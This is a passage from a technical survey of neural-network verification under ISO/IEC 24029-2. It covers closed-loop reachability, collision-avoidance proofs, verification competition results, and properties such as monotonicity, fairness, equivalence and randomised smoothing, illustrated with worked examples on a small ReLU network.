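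The developer's idea of the correct reasons can also be too narrow. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the explanation for a handwritten 2 includes dark background pixels as well as the stroke, because a white line there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. For a "road work" sign, the explanation lies mainly in the white area around the symbol. Another network they examined estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. Its explanations include the centre line and sometimes an area at the bottom of the picture where there is no line. Wu and colleagues argue that the network also needs to detect the absence of a line. Another expert might see the same pixels as evidence of a fault, and ISO/IEC anticipates this kind of debate.

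Formal methods are better suited to ruling out a particular wrong reason. Wu and colleagues describe a skin-disease classifier whose diagnosis should depend on the lesion and not on skin tone. If skin tone is one of the inputs, an assessor can hold the other inputs fixed and use the verifier to check whether any permitted skin tone changes the diagnosis. This check doesn't require ranking the inputs, and its result leaves little to debate. Finding one abductive explanation that omits skin tone is not enough, because the diagnosis may still depend on it. On the second domain, for example, the explanation {x2} omits x1, yet lowering x1 to 0.2 changes the decision when x2 is 0.6.

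ISO/IEC is more cautious about relevance in the Part 3 draft than in Part 2. It describes relevance as whether an output is acceptable, given how the inputs influenced it, and says that the analysis helps human operators to understand the output "subjectively". In a statistical assessment, each analysis is valid for only one input. Generalising from it can be difficult when the domain has many dimensions, because the interpretation can vary widely between inputs. Generalising also amplifies the bias of the person who interprets the results. In the draft, ISO/IEC recommends particular statistical methods for the other three properties but none for relevance.

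This warning also applies when assessors turn a human judgement into a requirement for automated tests, which Part 2 allows. An expert who looked at the example network's gradient only at (2, 1) might require x2 to rank first everywhere in D. The automated test would then fail the network at (0, 1), where both features have a gradient of 1.

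## Reachability in a closed loop, and reachability as output range

Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines reachability as whether an AI agent can reach certain states in its environment. An AI agent senses its environment and acts on it. For example, a network might take the tilt of a pendulum as input and output a force to keep it upright. Clause 5 describes the property as the "multi-step performance" of the network and its environment. The property can specify failure states the agent must avoid or goal states it must reach.

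Expressing the property requires an environment model, which describes how each action changes the agent's state. ISO/IEC distinguishes deterministic environments, where the current state and the action determine the next state, from stochastic ones, where chance also plays a part. The criterion is whether the agent can reach the set from given initial states or, in a stochastic environment, the probability that it will.

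### Two meanings of "reachable set"

Some researchers use "reachable set" for the output range, the set of all outputs a network produces on a domain in a single pass. Xiang, Tran and Johnson did so in the title of their 2017 paper on maximum sensitivity. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses "reachable advisories" in the same sense. It describes an aircraft collision avoidance system that combines a lookup table with the network trained to replace it. A verification tool checks, for each box of inputs, whether the advisories the network can give there are consistent with the table. The combined system then always agrees with the table, but this does not show that the table's advice prevents collisions.

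One can check stability and sensitivity from an output range, as with the example network's range from 1.4 to 2.6 around (2, 1).

The other meaning of "reachable set" is the set of states that a controller and its surroundings can reach over many steps. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) calls the corresponding task closed-loop verification and the single-pass task open-loop verification. Part 2 clearly means the closed loop, because an output range involves no environment model and no sequence of states. The two meanings coincide only when the network's output is itself the next state and the loop runs once.

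The calculations are still related, because at every control step a closed-loop tool has to bound the controller's output range on the current set of states before it can compute which states the environment could reach next.

### The closed-loop formula

Let S0 be the set of initial states, F the set of failure states, and g the environment model. The state then evolves as

s_{t+1} = g(s_t, N(s_t)),

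and the criterion for failure states is

for every s_0 in S0 and every t from 0 to T, s_t is not in F.

T is the horizon, the number of steps the claim covers. Clause 5 doesn't mention a horizon, so the assessor has to choose one or prove the claim for unlimited time.

Suppose the first input of the example network is always 2, and the second is a vehicle's distance s to the right of the centre of its lane. The network's output steers the vehicle, and the next state is s − a·f(2, s), where a describes how strongly the vehicle responds. The vehicle fails if s reaches 2. Both neurons are active when s is between −2 and 2, so f(2, s) = 2s and the next state is (1 − 2a)·s.

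With a = 0.25, the distance halves at each step. A vehicle that starts anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 never fails, because every state between 0 and 1.5 leads to one between 0 and 0.75.

With a = 1.25, each step multiplies the distance by −1.5. A vehicle that starts at 1 moves to −1.5 and then fails at 2.25. It would pass if the horizon were one step.

The network is the same in both cases, and so are its stability and sensitivity results. The reachability verdict therefore depends on both the network and the environment model. Part 2 sets conditions for comparing networks by each of the other three properties, but not by reachability. A fair comparison by a reachability criterion would need the same environment model, initial states and horizon.

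ISO/IEC also allows an open version of the criterion, in which formal methods determine the initial states from which the network satisfies it. With a = 0.25, these are all the states below 2. With a = 1.25, the only one is s = 0, because every other initial state eventually leads to failure. Unlike the largest stable box, this set is unique, because whether an initial state belongs to it depends only on the run from that state.

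Real environments also contain wind, sensor errors and other aircraft. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) models these influences as a disturbance that can take any value within fixed limits at each step. The claim then has to hold for every sequence of disturbances within those limits. This model is neither deterministic, because the state and the action don't determine the next state, nor stochastic, because it contains no probabilities. Clause 5 doesn't mention this case, but the claim is still either true or false, so the assessor can treat it like the deterministic case.

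### Failure states and goal states

The phrase "possible to be reached" suits failure states. A single run into F makes the system unsafe, so the assessor wants a proof that no such run exists. For goal states the phrase is too weak, because one successful run would satisfy it even if all the others missed the goal. Clause 5 says that the agent "shall reach" goal states, which requires a claim about every run:

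for every s_0 in S0, there is a t from 0 to T such that s_t is in G.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines this formula with the one for failure states and calls a system safe only if both hold.

Suppose the vehicle's goal is to come within 0.1 of the centre of the lane, and a is 0.25. Starting from 0.5, it gets there in three steps, and from 1.5 in four. With a horizon of three steps, some runs reach the goal, but not all.

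Tools often try to prove the stronger claim that all runs are in the goal set at the same step. This can fail even when every run reaches the goal. If the goal is the band from 0.3 to 0.6, every run reaches it within two steps. But the possible states range from 0.5 to 1.5 at the start, from 0.25 to 0.75 after one step and from 0.125 to 0.375 after two, so they are never all inside the band at the same step. Splitting the starting states at 0.6 and 1.2 fixes this, because each of the three groups lies entirely in the band at one of these steps.

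The runs in this example also leave the band after entering it, so an assessor has to specify whether "reach" means being at the goal at a certain time, arriving by that time, or staying there afterwards. Part 2 corresponds exactly to the closed-loop formula for failure states once the assessor fixes the environment model, initial states and horizon, but for goal states the assessor must also fix the meaning of "reach".

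### A false alarm after four steps

A tool follows a whole set of states at once, and any error in its bounds carries over to the next step. With a = 0.25, for example, the vehicle is safe. For s between 0.5 and 1.5, interval arithmetic gives the exact output range of f, from 1 to 3. But to bound s − 0.25·f from below, it combines the smallest s with the largest f and gets 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. This state cannot occur, because f is 3 only when s is 1.5.

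| Step | States the vehicle can reach | Bounds from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.25 to 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.125 to 0.375 | −0.88 to 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.06 to 0.19 | −1.56 to 1.81 |
| 4 | 0.03 to 0.09 | −2.47 to 2.59 |

At step four the upper bound passes 2, so the tool can no longer rule out failure. The true range halves at each step while the computed range grows by half, so after four steps the computed range is 81 times too wide. The bounds on the network are exact for each interval in the table, so the whole error comes from ignoring the link between s and f. Splitting the set of starting values in two only delays the false alarm to step six.

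*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) warns against the same shortcut. Computing the environment's part and the network's part of the next state separately and then adding the two sets gives a set larger than the true reachable set.

Rotation causes a similar error, which engineers call wrapping error. If an upright square of states turns by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright box around it after one step is 1.41 times as wide as the square. A tool that replaces the set with such a box at every step will have a box 16 times as wide as the square after eight steps, when the square has completed a full turn.

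### Sets that preserve the link

To preserve the link between s and f, one can write both in terms of the same unknown. Let s = 1 + 0.5·α, where α is between −1 and 1. Then f = 2 + α, and the next state is

1 + 0.5·α − 0.25·(2 + α) = 0.5 + 0.25·α,

which ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, as it should. A zonotope extends this idea to several dimensions. It consists of a centre plus a list of vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. When a tool has to approximate something, such as a ReLU that could be active or inactive, it adds a new factor to cover the error.

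Networks and physical systems often bend a set of states into a curved shape, which a zonotope cannot match exactly because its sides are flat. Polynomial zonotopes can have curved sides because they also allow powers and products of the factors. Kochdumper and colleagues approximate each neuron's activation function with a quadratic, compute the quadratic's effect on the set exactly, and widen the result to cover the approximation error.

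A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. *ReachNN* (2019) points out that Taylor models rely on derivatives, which ReLU networks do not have everywhere. It therefore approximates the network by Bernstein polynomials and uses Taylor models for the motion of the physical system.

Exact methods also exist. A hybrid zonotope has some factors that can only be −1 or 1, and these can record whether each ReLU is active. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that such a set can represent the exact reachable states of a ReLU network in a linear environment, and that the representation grows linearly with the number of steps. For the vehicle, each step adds eight continuous factors, two binary factors and seven equations. Searching the set for a failure is much harder than storing it, because after ten steps the 20 binary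 factors have about a million combinations.

Akinwande and colleagues chain all the steps of the loop into one large graph. Their tool, CLIPPER, encloses the nonlinear parts of the environment between linear bounds and applies linear bound propagation to the whole graph. This lets it express later states in terms of the initial one. It first computes rough boxes for each step. For the vehicle, the boxes in the table are enough to show that both neurons stay active through step three. The fourth state is then exactly s_0/16, and the false alarm disappears.

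When the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER can split the initial states, the undecided neurons or the states at an intermediate step. With the same number of splits, splitting intermediate states as well as initial ones reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 on one test problem and 1.7 on another.

### Collision avoidance in a closed loop

ISO/IEC 24029-2 illustrates the reachability criterion with a collision avoidance network that must avoid a set of collision states under a given environment model. Researchers have studied this case for the ACAS X family of systems, which advise pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft. The systems' decision tables are too large for many aircraft computers, and neural networks can compress them by a factor of about 1,000. Most published proofs about these networks cover a single pass through the network. For example, a proof may show that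 the network recommends a turn when another aircraft approaches head-on, but a correct first turn doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open-source neural network systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier, ReluVal, to find every advisory the networks could give somewhere in each cell. They assumed the networks could give any of these advisories anywhere in the cell, and computed all the cells the aircraft could enter one second later. They repeated this until a collision cell became reachable or the set of reachable cells stopped changing. In the second case, the proof covers all later times.

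A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. For VerticalCAS, with the other aircraft in level flight, Julian and Kochenderfer tested how much freedom the environment model could give the pilot. If the pilot followed each advisory with exactly the expected acceleration, the vertical separation was at least 390 feet when the aircraft met. If the acceleration could deviate by 5 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet, just above the 100-foot threshold. With a deviation of 6 feet per second squared, the guaranteed separation was only 12 feet, so the proof failed. The method overestimates the reachable states, so the failed proof doesn't show that a collision can happen.

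They also modelled pilots who respond up to three seconds late, and collision cells became reachable. The network would advise a descent while the pilot was still following earlier advice to climb, and then reverse its advice. The proof succeeded again with a rule that blocks repeated reversals. That rule lies outside the network, so a proof about the network alone couldn't have covered it.

The proof for HorizontalCAS required 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but only for speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. The proof failed when Julian and Kochenderfer gave the aircraft slightly more freedom in their turn rates. They then retrained the networks to alert more often, which allowed the proof to hold with turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not complete a proof with position errors of up to 5%, or in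 initial tests where both aircraft flew at the same speed.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks of an early prototype for uncrewed aircraft over ranges of speeds rather than fixed speeds. Their method rounds each position, speed and heading to a grid before passing it to the network, which leaves a finite number of possible inputs. Working back from the collision states, it computes the states one second earlier that could have led there, runs the networks to check whether they would give the necessary advisory, and repeats until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are out of each other's range. A path to a collision that starts with the aircraft out of range is a counterexample for the system with rounding, and Bak and Tran replay it on the original system to see whether the collision still happens.

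Finding a collision in the original system usually took less than a minute, even under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, immediate obedience and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof by restricting the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to a system that includes the rounding, and it checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft at these speeds can close by more than 2,000 feet in that time, so they could pass within 500 feet between checks. Bak and Tran note that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

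These results are consistent with the proof for HorizontalCAS. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, they also proved the prototype safe, with rounding, in about a minute. The collisions appear when the environment model allows other speeds, especially a slow aircraft and a fast intruder.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify computer-controlled physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for neural controllers. Four tools attempted up to 23 instances of 12 benchmark problems involving systems such as cars, pendulums, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft.

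| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

One of immrax's two refutations is doubtful, because the results table lists the instance as refuted while the text reports a proof. Only CORA solved the problem of balancing a pole on a cart, and it had to shrink each range of initial values to 40% of its original width. No tool solved the docking problem, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulated runs looked safe, but CORA's bounds grew too large to prove safety.

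All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Even so, CORA took 33 seconds on the quadrotor and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes, while JuliaReach could prove the claim only for initial ranges a hundredth as wide. Training a controller on whole sets of states can make verification much faster. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a normally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets.

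Whether a claim holds can also depend on the environment model. In one VerticalCAS instance, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and descends at 22.5 feet per second. The pilot can choose among several accelerations after most advisories, and tools that cannot follow all the choices may assume a fixed strategy. CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the claim for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration and refuted it for one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together.

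The official specification covers all the pilot's choices, so the refutation shows that it does not hold. Both strategies passed at 19.5 feet per second, but this doesn't prove the official claim, because an acceleration that keeps the aircraft further apart now could lead to worse advice later.

In the pendulum benchmark, the angle has to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. immrax, which can only model a controller that reacts continuously, refuted the claim. Akinwande and colleagues tested the same benchmark with the pendulum's motion divided into discrete steps and also report that the claim is false. The network, the initial states and the required angles are therefore not enough to determine the verdict, so a report also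 has to state how the controller's timing and the pendulum's motion were modelled.

Akinwande and colleagues used discrete steps for all 12 instances they took from the 2025 competition. Of the eight whose claims hold with discrete steps, CLIPPER certified six and CORA five. CLIPPER needed 79 seconds for a wheeled robot that CORA certified in 13, probably because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and the robot's motion rotates them. An earlier solver, OvertPoly, took more than an hour.

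### Random environments

A claim about every possible run can be stricter than an engineer wants. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that ordinary reachability analysis classifies a system as unsafe even if a collision requires a very unlikely pattern of accelerations. Julian and Kochenderfer had the same difficulty. Their advisory tables came from a probabilistic model, but they had to use narrower limits on the aircraft's movements in their proof, because any possible collision, however improbable, would count against it.

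For a stochastic environment, a natural formula is

for every s_0 in S0, P(s_t is in F for some t from 0 to T) ≤ p.

Suppose the vehicle's response a is random, with a 90% probability of being 0.25 and a 10% probability of being 1.25 at each step. A vehicle that starts at 1 fails within four steps only if the first two responses are both 1.25, so the probability is 1%. A vehicle that starts at 0.5 fails in that time only if all four responses are 1.25, so the probability is 0.01%.

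ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't specify whether the probability has to be acceptable for each initial state or only on average. The highest probability for any initial state between 0.5 and 1.5 is 1%, but the average is about 0.6% if all initial states are equally likely. With a limit of 0.8%, the vehicle would fail under the first reading and pass under the second. The formula above uses the first reading, which is safer because it doesn't depend on how often each initial state occurs.

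The environment model must also specify whether the random events are independent. If a faulty part keeps the response constant throughout a run, still with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the probability of failure within four steps is 10% from every starting state.

Probabilistic model checking computes such numbers by working backwards. Let p_k(s) be the probability of failing within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure state, and p_0(s) is 0 for all other states. For states between −2 and 2,

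p_k(s) = 0.9·p_{k−1}(0.5·s) + 0.1·p_{k−1}(−1.5·s).

From s = 1, two steps give 0.9·0 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.01, as before. Since the vehicle has infinitely many states, a tool has to group them into cells and use the highest probability in each cell. This gives an upper bound on the risk. Smaller cells usually tighten the bound but require more computation.

A barrier certificate bounds the probability of failure without following the system step by step. It is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 on every failure state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever failing from s_0 is then at most B(s_0). For the vehicle, B(s) = s²/4 meets these conditions. When s is between −2 and 2, the average of B after one step is 0.9·0.25 + 0.1·2.25 = 0.45 times its current value, and B also decreases on average when s is below −2.

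From s_0 = 1, this certificate limits the risk to 25% over unlimited time. The true risk is slightly above 1%, so the bound is valid but loose. Using the fifth power of |s|/2 instead lowers the bound to about 3%. Finding a good function for a large network is difficult, and a tool still has to verify across the whole state space that the condition on averages holds.

### Stability or sensitivity in a loop

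The Part 3 draft describes reachability as "a variation of the stability or sensitivity properties", with the agent in a loop. According to the draft, stability and sensitivity tests treat each input as independent, while the inputs in a reachability test form a coherent sequence.

The description is accurate if it refers to the whole loop. Together, t steps of the network and its environment form a single function from s_0 to s_t, and the claim that its output stays outside F for every s_0 in S0 has the same form as an ordinary verification query. But because the function includes the environment, stability or sensitivity results for the network alone cannot replace a proof about the whole loop. For example, the vehicles with a = 0.25 and a = 1.25 have the same network, but only one of them is safe.

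A sensitivity bound on the network limits how fast two runs can move apart. The example network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so a difference between two states grows by a factor of at most 1 + 2a per step. With a = 0.25, this factor is 1.5, the same growth that caused the false alarm. The bound ignores the direction of the network's response, and here the response steers the vehicle back towards the centre.

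The draft also suggests that a robust network helps to keep the agent from drifting into a predefined set of states. This can be true, depending on a. If a sensor misreads s by up to 0.1, the network's output changes by at most 0.2. With a = 0.25, this shifts the next state by at most 0.05, and because the loop halves earlier shifts at every step, the total never exceeds 0.1. With a = 1.25, the same error shifts the next state by up to 0.25, and that shift then grows by half at every step.

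In the draft, ISO/IEC warns that statistical tests can miss sequences that lead to failure. It recommends them only when the output space has few dimensions and there are enough test sequences to cover the possibilities. The second condition is hard to meet for the collision avoidance prototype. Its networks have only five possible advisories, but over 100 seconds these can form 5^100 sequences.

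Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft were approaching each other's altitude. The batches averaged 0.07 collisions each, so most contained none. An assessor who ran one batch without a collision could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about two in a million such encounters end in a collision. That would be a sound statistical result, but the deterministic criterion in Part 2 would still be false, because the backward search found collisions. In one of them, the aircraft that follows the advisories was flying at 964 feet per second, whereas in every collision in the 150 million random simulations it was flying no faster than 343 feet per second.

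## Properties that researchers verify and the standard does not define

The four properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2 concern a network's response to its input, either in single runs or in a loop with its environment. Researchers also verify claims that limit a single output, compare two runs or two networks, bound a probability, or let something other than the input vary. Such a claim counts as one of the four properties if its formula follows from the standard's wording once someone makes the choices the standard leaves open.

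### Limits on a single output

ISO/IEC notes that a reachability criterion can express safety properties that go "beyond input-output properties", but never defines input-output properties. Researchers use the term for any query of the form "for every x in D, N(x) lies in Y". The best-known examples are ten properties of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, first published with the solver Reluplex in 2017. In one of them, the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft, and the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" must stay below a limit b:

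for every x in D, N_clear(x) ≤ b.

This claim limits the score itself rather than its variation, so it is not a sensitivity claim. If both inputs of the example network lie between 0 and 3, f never exceeds 6, so it meets a limit of 7. Adding 10 to every output leaves the variation unchanged but breaks the limit.

An upper bound b on a score isn't a natural stability claim, because the score may vary freely below b. Other ACAS Xu properties are closer to stability claims. If a property rules out "clear of conflict" in some region, the assessor can merge the other four advisories into a single answer, "alert", and require that answer throughout the region. ISO/IEC 24029-2 allows this because the assessor defines the output value space.

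Ladner and colleagues report on 186 of these queries, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each. Three tools settled every query within a limit of 116 seconds, proving 139 and refuting 47, whereas in the original experiments some queries took days and others never finished. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation, settled almost half.

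In other cases the acceptable outputs depend on the input. The LinearizeNN benchmark checks whether an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear model of itself. Its developers added a connection that carries the input through to the output, so that an ordinary query could compare the two. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, proving 59. The ml4acopf benchmark covers networks that predict settings for a power grid. Its developers built the calculation of constraint violations into the network because the query language has no sine or cosine. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 queries and refuted 6.

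Extending this technique until the combined network outputs only "requirement met" or "requirement not met" would turn almost any claim about a network into a stability claim about the combined network. "Stability" would then no longer distinguish one property from another, so it's more useful to ask whether a claim about the original network's output fits the definition.

### Monotonicity

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. For the first input of the example network, the formula is

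for every x and x′ in D with x1 ≤ x′1 and x2 = x′2, f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The network can violate this only where f falls as x1 rises, which happens only when the second neuron is active and the first is not. There x1 − x2 is positive and x1 + x2 is negative, so x1 lies between x2 and −x2, which requires x2 to be negative. The claim therefore holds wherever x2 ≥ 0. It fails at x2 = −1, where f falls from 0 to −2 as x1 rises from −1 to 1. The function f is monotonic in x2 everywhere.

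Engineers often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. For example, an engineer might know that a certain stress cannot fall as a certain load grows. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives "partial input monotony" as a requirement for surrogate models, the networks that replace slow aircraft simulations. "Partial" means the requirement covers only some of the inputs.

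The stability test that Ducoffe and colleagues applied to such networks would not detect a violation, because it allows larger stresses to change by 5% in either direction when the loads change by up to 5%. A network that predicted 4% less stress for every 5% increase in load could pass the test.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can express monotonicity directly. The assessor declares the network twice and marks the second declaration "equal-to" the first. According to Roy and colleagues, this lets a solver transfer bounds between the copies. Under version 1.0, users had to merge the copies into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

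Four tools each refuted all 50 queries in the 2026 competition's new benchmark on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received the proposers' description of the benchmark, so it is unclear whether anyone expected these networks to be monotonic. By contrast, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 queries in a benchmark on networks used in computer systems. Some of those queries claim monotonicity for networks that estimate the size of database results or choose video quality, and the rest bound prediction errors.

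A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins tests a local version of the property. It starts from known sensor readings, shifts them by 5% to 20% in one direction, and compares the predicted remaining life of a component with the original prediction. The tool can compute the original prediction in advance, so it has to search over only one input. The benchmark also covers robustness and expected output ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 of its queries, proving 45 and refuting 17.

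Monotonicity is close to sensitivity, but it fits only if "variation" includes the sign of a change, and the word normally means only the size. On that reading, an assessor could allow only upward changes of the input and require the change in output to be at least zero, because a sensitivity threshold in Part 2 can also be a lower limit. The Part 3 draft includes a similar directional check, which adds a positive phrase to a text. The draft lists this test among its stability examples but describes it as testing "sensitivity to vocabulary", so monotonicity has no clear place there either.

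### Individual fairness

Individual fairness requires a network to treat two people alike if they differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. If x1 is the protected attribute, the formula is

for every x and x′ in D with x2 = x′2, class(x) = class(x′).

Suppose both inputs of the example network range from 0 to 3. At x2 = 0.6, the network's answer is "no" when x1 is 0.3 and "yes" when x1 is 1, so the network is unfair. If x1 is always at least 0.5, the answer is "yes" exactly when x2 is above 0.5, whatever the value of x1. The network is then fair, and both answers still occur.

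This is possible because the formula compares only inputs with exactly the same x2. Many people would also want to compare similar applicants, whose x2 and x′2 differ by up to ε. On a continuous domain, allowing this difference brings back the problem with plain pairwise robustness, so the property would also need a confidence threshold or a gap in the domain.

For one fixed applicant, fairness is a stability claim in which only the protected attribute varies, like the earlier check of whether skin tone changes a diagnosis. The full fairness claim requires this stability for every applicant, each with their own domain and expected decision, and Part 2 has no criterion that covers many domains at once.

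Relevance seems related but is too weak. A protected attribute can rank last in importance and still change some decisions.

### Two networks

Developers often compress a network before installing it on a small device. Quantisation stores its numbers with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights or neurons that seem unimportant. An equivalence claim compares the original network N with the compressed network N′:

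for every x in D, |N(x) − N′(x)| ≤ δ.

Suppose compression changes one weight in the example network, giving f′(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + 0.9·x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). With both inputs between 0 and 3, the two outputs differ by 0.1·x2, which is at most 0.3. The decisions can still differ. At (2, 0.51), f is 1.02 and f′ is about 0.97, so the decision is "yes" only for the original network.

Analysing each network separately does not establish this bound. The outputs of f range from 0 to 6 and those of f′ from 0 to 5.7, and these ranges alone would allow a difference of 6. *SimCert* (2026) describes methods that run both networks side by side and track the difference at each layer. In the example, the first neurons differ by at most 0.3 and the second neurons do not differ, which gives the exact answer. According to *SimCert*, worst-case bounds on the outputs can become very wide for larger networks,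 and it offers a probabilistic certificate instead.

Another approach reuses the proof for the original network. To prove a claim, a solver rules out combinations of active and inactive neurons, and a small set of conflicting constraints can often rule out many combinations at once. *MUC-G4* (2025) checks whether the same conflicts still occur in the compressed network. The conflicts carried over well after quantisation, which mostly preserves the neurons' states. After pruning, they did so less reliably, and the search took longer.

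In VNN-LIB 2.0, an assessor can mark a network as "isomorphic-to" another, meaning that both have the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues suggest this for checking equivalence after retraining or quantisation. The language requires both sides of a comparison to have the same number type, so a query can compare a 32-bit output with an 8-bit one only if the quantised network converts its output first.

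The 2026 competition had a benchmark of isomorphic ACAS Xu networks, which also has no published description. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the benchmark's 50 queries and refuted the other 4. PyRAT, the next best tool, proved 40 and refuted none.

Equivalence doesn't correspond to any of the four properties. If one network always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", both are perfectly stable, but they never agree. Part 2 allows assessors to compare networks by a criterion, but the comparison shows only how well each network meets that criterion. In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC recommends checking whether a network still meets its thresholds after a change of arithmetic, but f and f′ could both meet them while giving different answers.

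### The probability of a violation

Some claims tolerate violations as long as they are rare. For a random input x with a stated distribution, the formula is

P(N(x) is not in Y) ≤ p.

The Part 3 draft includes this approach in its subclause on statistical reliability engineering, which covers how to estimate the probability that a robustness property is violated and cites *A statistical approach to assessing neural network robustness* (2019) by Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar. The draft requires an assessor to set a critical probability in advance, and the system "shall be considered robust" if its violation probability is lower.

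A network can therefore pass even though the assessor knows of counterexamples. In the square that extends 0.51 in each direction from (2, 1), the example network outputs "no" for about 1% of the inputs. If all inputs in the square are equally likely and the critical probability is 2%, the network is robust under the draft but fails the stability criterion in Part 2.

The probability also depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at the edge of the square, the probability falls to about one in ten million. If a faulty sensor always reports the lowest possible x2, the probability rises to 100%. A proof that covers the whole square would not need an assumption about the distribution.

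A stability claim can be false even when the probability of a violation is zero. On the square that extends exactly 0.5 from (2, 1), the only violations lie on the edge where x2 = 0.5. A random point in the square has zero probability of landing on that edge, because a line has no area, but the violations there still make the claim false.

Sampling adds further uncertainty, since 300 random inputs from the larger square would all receive "yes" about 5% of the time. Ordinary sampling soon becomes impractical for rarer violations, so Webb and his co-authors use multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. In the example, f is at most 1.184 for a tenth of the inputs and at most 1 for about a tenth of those, which multiplies to about 1%. A one-in-a-billion event would need nine such steps, and a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate each one.

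Formal methods can also bound a probability. If the same square is cut into 100 horizontal strips of equal height, a tool can prove "yes" for all except the lowest, so the probability of a violation is at most 1%. This bound is certain if the distribution is right. The draft's approach therefore differs from a proof in its reliance on sampling as well as its use of a probability.

Reachability is the only criterion in Part 2 that involves a probability, and it does so only for stochastic environments. ISO/IEC introduced it for multi-step behaviour. Applying it to random noise, with the noise as the environment and a wrong answer as a failure state, would be artificial because the network's action would have no effect on its next input.

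The draft also suggests measuring the uncertainty of a model's predictions by their entropy, with lower entropy as a sign of greater robustness. This measure can mislead, because multiplying all the scores by 10 lowers the entropy without changing any decision.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses probabilities to build a new classifier. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability q above one half, this answer cannot change within a straight-line distance of

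σ·Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

At (2, 1) with σ = 0.25, the example network outputs "yes" for a share q = 97.7% of noisy copies. That corresponds to two standard deviations, so the certified radius is 2·0.25 = 0.5. In practice, an assessor has to estimate q from a sample of runs. With 10,000 runs, the assessor could typically be 99.9% confident that q is at least 97.3%, which lowers the certified radius to 0.48.

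The claim fits Part 2's definition of stability, but it applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Their outputs can differ. At (0.55, 0.55), f is 1.1 and the network outputs "yes", but it outputs "yes" for only about 47% of noisy copies of that point, so the smoothed classifier outputs "no". An assessor can use the certificate only if the deployed system also applies the noise and the vote.

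### Changes to the weights or the training data

Hardware faults and rounding can alter a network's weights while its input stays the same. If N_W is the network with weights W, the claim is

for every W′ within w of W, class(N_W′(x0)) = class(N_W(x0)).

Suppose each of the four weights in the first layer of the example network can be off by up to w. At (2, 1), the first neuron's sum can fall to 3 − 3w and the second's can rise to 1 + 3w, so f is at least 2 − 6w. The decision holds as long as w is below 1/6.

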